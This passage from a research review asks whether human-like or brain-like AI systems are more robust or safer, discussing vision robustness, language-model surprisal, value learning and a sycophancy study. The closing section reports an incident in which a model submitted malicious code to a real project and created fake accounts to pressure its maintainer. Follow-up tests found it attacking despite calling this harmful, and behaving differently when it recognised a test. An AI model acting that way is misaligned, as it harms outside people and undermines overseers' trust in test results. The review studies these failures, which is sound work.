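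The evidence on optimized attacks comes only from smaller comparisons. *Adversarial Alignment* found that more accurate ordinary networks took somewhat larger perturbations to fool, and the newer general-purpose training recipe in Gavrikov and Keuper's study more than doubled accuracy under a very weak attack. But at the perturbation limits benchmarks normally use, networks without adversarial training or another dedicated defense typically label almost no attacked pictures correctly. Ordinary scaling therefore seems to make attacks slightly harder without preventing them.

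Scale does help when training includes attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues set their CIFAR-10 record of 73.7 percent robust accuracy by combining adversarial training with a large network and a great deal of artificial training data. Their scaling formulas predict that this approach will improve slowly and level off at about 90 percent, and that getting much beyond the record by scale alone is impractical. The networks that gained most against attacks did so through training aimed at attacks, not as a byproduct of becoming larger or more brain-like.

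### A parallel in language

Language models show a similar break between performance and one kind of human likeness. People read unexpected words more slowly, and researchers can use a language model to estimate how unexpected each word is. This quantity, called surprisal, is

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word that the model gives a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one it gives a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. If the model's expectations resemble a reader's, the reader should take longer to read words with higher surprisal.

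In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) tested 13 models from two families on two sets of reading times. Larger models predict the next word better, but within each family, the better a model was at predicting text, the worse its surprisal fit the reading times. The larger models especially underestimated how long people spend on names. This may be because a model trained on vast amounts of text can easily predict a surname that a human reader still has to slow down for.

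Later work traced much of the effect to training data and rare words. In another 2023 paper, Oh and Schuler varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fit them less well as training continued. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) found that the mismatch was greatest for the rarest words, which large models learn to predict far more accurately than people do. The large models use more of the preceding text and learn stronger links between nearby words.

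This resembles the turning point in vision, where networks first become more human-like as they learn the task and then start using clues that people don't. But the pattern doesn't hold for every measure of likeness. Gokce and colleagues cite work by Antonello and colleagues in which larger language models predicted fMRI recordings better. The reading-time result also doesn't measure robustness, since a model that gives a rare name a higher probability than a person would may be no easier to mislead.

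### Whether robustness requires likeness

Large networks have gone from worse than people to as good or better at handling common corruptions and other visible distortions, while their neural likeness leveled off and their errors remained about as different from people's as before. This kind of robustness can therefore improve without greater likeness. The results don't show that a network with no likeness at all could be robust, since every accurate network in these comparisons still predicts brain activity to some degree. This may be because any system that recognizes objects has to separate them in roughly similar ways.

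The same probably holds for natural distribution shifts. Linsley and colleagues found that likeness to IT stopped rising with accuracy on these tests too, but this evidence is weaker because large networks are familiar with the test styles. Greater likeness is not necessary for learning from few examples either, since the BEiT networks in Sucholutsky and Griffiths's survey learned well despite being among the least human-like.

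To resist deliberate attacks, a model must by definition be like people in one narrow way, by ignoring the small changes that people ignore. Broader likeness isn't necessary, because adversarially trained networks resist small perturbations but still sort pictures differently from people and monkeys.

Less is known about whether human likeness helps models fail gracefully. AligNet's human judgments made networks less confident on comparisons people find hard, and the portrait test shows that very accurate models can still be poor at estimating whether their own answers are right. But a model could also learn when it is likely to be wrong from a record of its own mistakes, without human data. Researchers would have to compare the two methods on the same model to find out whether human judgments add anything that this record does not.

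## Human likeness as a stand-in for safety

Human likeness could be useful even if it doesn't make a system robust. If human-like systems reliably turned out to be safer, a developer could treat a likeness score as a sign of safety, just as a doctor can treat a fever as a sign of infection even though the fever didn't cause it. A safe system has to resist noise and attacks, but it also has to do what people intend and avoid harming them, even in situations that nobody tested. Several researchers argue that human likeness should help with this. The most direct test so far found at most a weak link between the brain likeness of 12 models and how easily they agreed with false claims.

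### Why human-like systems might be safer

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for neuroscientists and for funders of AI safety research. They argue that people are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people cope with new situations, explore the world safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. In their view, these abilities depend on how the brain is built and how it learns, so AI systems that copied the right parts of the brain might have them too.

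Besides robustness, they expect a human-like system to be better at understanding what an instruction means. A person asked to get rid of everything on the kitchen table would know to spare the laptop, but a household robot without human ideas of cause, context and social norms might throw it out.

They also hope that a humanlike model would fail in familiar ways. People have long experience with human intelligence, so they can often foresee how it will fail. A supervisor can guess that someone might mistake a wolf for a dog in poor light and can plan for it, but few people would guess that a network might classify what looks like random noise as a cat with high confidence.

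One of the roadmap's most concrete proposals is a "sensory digital twin", a network trained to predict how an animal's neurons respond to any image. Researchers could then analyze the twin to find out what makes the animal's vision robust. Extrapolating from ten earlier studies, Mineault and colleagues estimate that explaining 80 percent of the predictable variation in neurons' responses would take about 3 hours of recording for monkey V1, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for monkey V4. These estimates mostly apply to new images of the same kind as the training images. An attacker looks for images of a different kind, so a twin could reach 80 percent and still fail to capture whatever makes the animal robust.

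### Shared concepts and shared values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems can't share people's values until they share the concepts people use to understand the world. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had earlier worked out one version of this argument in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, which gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes everybody knows what a bike lane is might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

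The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a method for working out what people want from what they do. Suppose Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery leads through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. The standard method assumes that she knows the city perfectly, and concludes that she prefers the restaurant. Rane and colleagues estimate her preferences and her beliefs together:

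P(R, T | route) ∝ P(route | R, T) · P(R, T)

R is what Alice wants, T is how she thinks she can move around the city, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose all four combinations of preference and knowledge are equally likely at first, and she always goes to the place she prefers if she thinks she can reach it. Her trip to the restaurant rules out only the combination in which she prefers the bakery and knows about the unlocked building. She prefers the restaurant in two of the remaining three, so the probability that she prefers it is 2/3, whereas the standard method would put it at 1. If she later goes to the bakery when an open street leads there, the probability falls to 0.

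The researchers tested both methods on simulated mazes with this structure. In the hardest case, the simulated person reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method picked the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method picked the right one, as did 70 of 100 human participants.

They also give a limit on how much a system can lose by ignoring a person's beliefs. The limit is the largest possible reward, times the size of the error in T, times γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. The last factor is 90 for γ = 0.9 and 9,900 for γ = 0.99, so misjudging what people believe can do far more damage in tasks with distant consequences.

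The argument is sound, but it supports understanding people's concepts more than having the same ones. The successful observer knows that the building is unlocked and that Alice doesn't know it. An observer that shared her beliefs about the city could work out what she wants, but couldn't tell her about the shortcut. A system quite unlike a person could still have a good model of what people believe. Likeness scores measure how similar two systems are, so they could miss this ability.

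In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether similarity to humans itself helps. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were. A simple learning program then repeatedly chose one of ten actions, received a slightly noisy version of its human rating, and used that to predict the ratings of other actions. In place of the descriptions, the program had only a table of similarities between the actions, which came from one of about 20 language models.

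The table determines how the program generalizes. Suppose the program learns that people rate stealing candy 40 points below average. If the table gives stealing candy and shoplifting a similarity of 0.9, the program predicts that shoplifting is 36 points below average (0.9 × 40) and avoids it. If the similarity is 0.1, the program predicts that shoplifting is only 4 points below average and may try it to learn how people rate it.

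When the program chose among actions it had never tried, more human-like tables led to better choices. Likeness correlated at 0.63 with the average morality of the chosen actions and at −0.69 with the number of immoral ones. The results were less clear during learning, when a real system could already do harm. More human-like tables still led to higher average morality, but also to slightly more immoral actions (a correlation of 0.14). The same pattern appeared for three of the nine other values the researchers tested.

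In a control experiment, they replaced the language model's table with one based on human judgments or one based only on the length of each description. The numbers show how many of 1,000 choices were bad:

| What the program had to learn | With human similarities | With similarities in length |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 38 | 594 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 |
| Length of the description | 72 | 31 |

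Human similarities helped a lot with human values but were the worse choice for an unrelated task. Text length is a weak comparison, though. A similarity table based on something meaningful, such as the legal penalty for each action, would better test whether the similarities have to be human.

Likeness mattered much less when nine large language models read the descriptions and made the choices themselves. The correlation between likeness and the number of immoral actions was only −0.16, and most of the models averaged fewer than one immoral action. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences. These models are also closer to the systems that people use.

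### Brain likeness and giving in to false claims

In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared brain likeness with sycophancy, a safety-related tendency of models to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. They tested 12 downloadable vision-language models (models that answer questions about images), ranging from 256 million to 10 billion parameters.

To measure brain likeness, the researchers took features from the part of each model that processes images. They used regression on these features to predict fMRI recordings of eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, and scored each model separately on six groups of visual areas. The group they call V1–V3 also includes human V4.

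To measure sycophancy, they showed each model 128 photographs with false claims about them, such as that a clearly visible dog wasn't there. The claims came in five categories and ten levels of persuasion, from a simple assertion to invented statistics and appeals to authority. This made 6,400 prompts per model and 76,800 in total. The model had to agree or disagree with each claim. If it disagreed, a second message pressed it to agree.

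The table shows six of the 12 models, in order of V1–V3 likeness:

| Model | Overall brain likeness | V1–V3 likeness | Agreed at first | Agreed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.416 | 0.362 | 13.4% | 73.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.408 | 0.356 | 9.6% | 60.2% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.393 | 0.350 | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.405 | 0.340 | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.382 | 0.329 | 88.6% | 98.6% |
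| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.369 | 0.273 | 82.3% | 99.5% |

Overall brain likeness did not significantly predict how often a model gave in (r = −0.255, p = 0.424). The correlation was stronger for V1–V3, at −0.441. Shah and colleagues consider it reliable because its 95 percent confidence interval, from −0.740 to −0.031, excludes zero. They calculated this interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the 12 models and recomputing the correlation, a method called bootstrapping. They suggest that a model with an accurate record of edges and positions has a firmer basis for rejecting a false claim.

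Bootstrap intervals are often too narrow with so few models. The ordinary test of a correlation gives

t = r √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = −0.441 × 3.16 / 0.90 ≈ −1.55

With 12 models, this correlation has a p-value of about 0.15, so a correlation at least this strong would appear in about one in seven such studies even if there were no link. The usual formula gives a confidence interval of −0.81 to 0.18, which includes zero. The researchers' permutation test, which shuffles the sycophancy rates among the models, gives a p-value of 0.071, but that counts only negative correlations.

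Shah and colleagues also removed one model at a time and found that the correlation stayed negative in all 12 cases. They put the probability of this by chance below 0.001, but that calculation treats the 12 results as independent, even though any two of them share ten models. The correlation for areas that respond to scenes passed the same check, although it was only −0.178.

There is little evidence that the early visual areas are special. The researchers compared the four models that gave in less than half the time with the other eight. Relative to how much the models varied, the difference in brain likeness was larger in the scene areas than in V1–V3. Of the 30 correlations between the six groups of areas and the five categories of claim, only the one between V1–V3 and claims that a visible object was absent had a p-value below 0.05, at 0.040. One or two such results would be expected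 by chance, and the threshold after correcting for 30 tests would be about 0.0017.

The sycophancy scores also have problems. Every claim was false, so a model that always answers "disagree" would get a perfect score without using the picture. SmolVLM-500M agreed with almost none of the claims at first, while a smaller model in the same family agreed with nearly 90 percent, so the two may simply default to different answers. Two LFM-2-VL models of very different sizes also had identical scores on every measure of sycophancy, which would be very unlikely if their answers depended on the pictures. Adding true claims to the test would show which models can distinguish them from false ones.

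### Three conditions for a stand-in

Human likeness would be a useful sign of safety only if it predicted failures in the systems people use, kept predicting them after developers started training models to score high on it, and provided information that direct safety tests don't.

The evidence on the first condition is poor. Average brain scores barely predicted resistance to attacks in Hoak and colleagues' survey of image classifiers. In Shah and colleagues' study of sycophancy, models gave in 63 percent of the time on average. If the correlation of −0.441 between V1–V3 likeness and sycophancy is real, a model one standard deviation above average in likeness would be predicted to give in 47 percent of the time, give or take about 34 percentage points. A developer who picked the model with the highest likeness would get Qwen2-VL-2B, which gave in 73 percent of the time.

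Most of these models are also much smaller than today's leading systems, and outsiders can't compute brain scores for models whose internal activity is secret. Brain likeness has leveled off among the most accurate vision networks, so it may not distinguish well between the strongest models. The brain recordings come from people and animals looking at pictures, or from people reading or listening to stories, which is unlike the decisions that systems make when they write software or carry out tasks on the internet.

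Developers can also raise likeness without improving robustness, which is a problem for the second condition. Training on edge maps and blurring CLIP's input both made networks more human-like in some ways but less robust. A company could use such methods to raise its product's human-likeness score while making the product less robust.

Wynn and colleagues got more encouraging results. When they gradually moved each language model's similarity judgments toward the human ones, the learning program improved on every measure. But those judgments were about the same actions the program had to choose between. A company would more likely train for a general human-likeness score and hope that it carried over.

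In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) directly changed how brain-like language models were. They trained three small models to keep predicting text while making their internal activity useless for predicting fMRI recordings of people reading. A comparison model had the same training, but with the recordings in shuffled order. On more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other language skills, the less brain-like models generally did worse, although the results for GPT-2 were weaker. Models trained to be more brain-like did better than the others.

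This shows that likeness can matter for language skills, but the experiment lacks an important control. Recordings of people reading reflect the meaning and grammar of the text, so removing everything that predicts them also removes information about the text. Removing what predicts shuffled recordings doesn't take away comparable information. Removing features that predict some other property of the text, such as how common each word is, would show whether the loss has anything to do with the brain. Merlin and Toneva note that other researchers expect brain-like language models to be safer, but Merlin and Toneva's tests measure language skills. It remains unknown whether training for brain likeness would make a model safer.

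Shah and colleagues' published scores allow a small test of the third condition. The simplest direct measure, which requires no brain scans, is how often a model agrees with a false claim before anyone presses it. Across the 12 models, this first-round rate correlates at 0.82 with how often a model that first disagreed gives in later. V1–V3 likeness correlates with giving in later at −0.45, but controlling for the first-round rate, using the same partial correlation as in the survey of 491 networks, reduces this to −0.07. With so few models, likeness could still make some contribution, but there is no sign of one in these scores.

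Image attacks are also easy to test directly, because a developer who can measure a network's brain likeness can run AutoAttack on the same network. Likeness would be more valuable for predicting failures that nobody has thought to test. To show that it can do this, researchers would have to use it to predict the results of a new test more accurately than they could from existing tests.

### Copying people's faults

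People are an odd model for safety, since they fight wars, hold prejudices and fall for manipulation. Mineault and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that engineers should copy only selected traits, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds.

This reply is a good one for someone looking to the brain for ideas, but it weakens the case for likeness as a sign of safety. A developer who wants only some human traits needs to know which ones make people safe, and could then test for those directly instead of aiming for the highest possible likeness score.

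Sycophancy is a good example, because people also give in to persuasion. Shah and colleagues found that claims backed by statistics succeeded 86.5 percent of the time, while extreme pressure succeeded 40 percent of the time. They compare this with people's susceptibility to arguments that look like evidence. A more human-like model might therefore be easier to mislead with such arguments. Copying human vision also wouldn't remove every weakness to altered images, since small changes can sway people's judgments of pictures.

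Shared errors also make supervision less useful. Suppose that a model and the person checking its work are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the person makes the same kind of mistake on only 20 percent of the model's errors and can catch the rest. With an error consistency of 0.5, both are wrong in

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

of all cases. The person is then wrong on 60 percent of the model's errors. Human-like mistakes may be easier to foresee in general but harder to notice one by one. Which matters more depends on whether people are planning for the system's failures in advance or checking its answers.

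The way people see things is a poor guide for some tasks. Human similarity judgments were worse than text length at predicting text length, and networks for satellite images rely more on texture than on shape, which people favor. More human-like similarity tables gave Wynn and colleagues' program no reliable advantage even in predicting human ratings of how difficult new actions would be. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

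They reply that learning human values is closely tied to seeing things in a human way. This is reasonable for judging whether an action is cruel or unfair, but less convincing for finding a security hole in a million lines of code, where a safe system may need to notice things that people overlook. Human likeness could at best indicate safety on tasks where human judgment is the standard.

### Knowing what is harmful and acting on it

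A system can represent a situation exactly as people do and still act badly in it. A con artist needs to understand how the victim sees things, and a program that works out what someone doesn't know could use that knowledge to help or cheat them. Wynn and colleagues partly agree, describing human-like representations as helpful but not sufficient for learning human values.

A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, illustrates the gap. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

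In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published that October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted into this summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue the task or asked it about the situation.

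With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task's limits. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

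The researchers studied the models' actions, answers and written reasoning, but not their internal representations. Mythos 5 may have represented the maintainer as a real person throughout and attacked anyway, or working on the task may have changed how it represented the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, because its invalid arguments always favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Motivated reasoning would fit the second explanation but doesn't establish it.

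Both explanations are a problem for likeness scores based on human judgments. Researchers usually get these scores by giving a model questions or pictures outside any task, and Mythos 5 often gave good answers in that setting. A model could agree with people about which actions are harmful and still take those actions while pursuing a goal.

The investigation also shows why a measure of internal activity would be useful. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60 percent of the time, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1 percent of runs or fewer. But the later models also recognized more often that the scenario was a test, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect one. Researchers could try to find out what a model represents during a task, and whether this predicts what it does when it believes nobody is testing it. They wouldn't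 need to compare the model with a brain to do this. In the Mythos 5 case, just knowing whether the model represented the maintainer as a real person would have helped.
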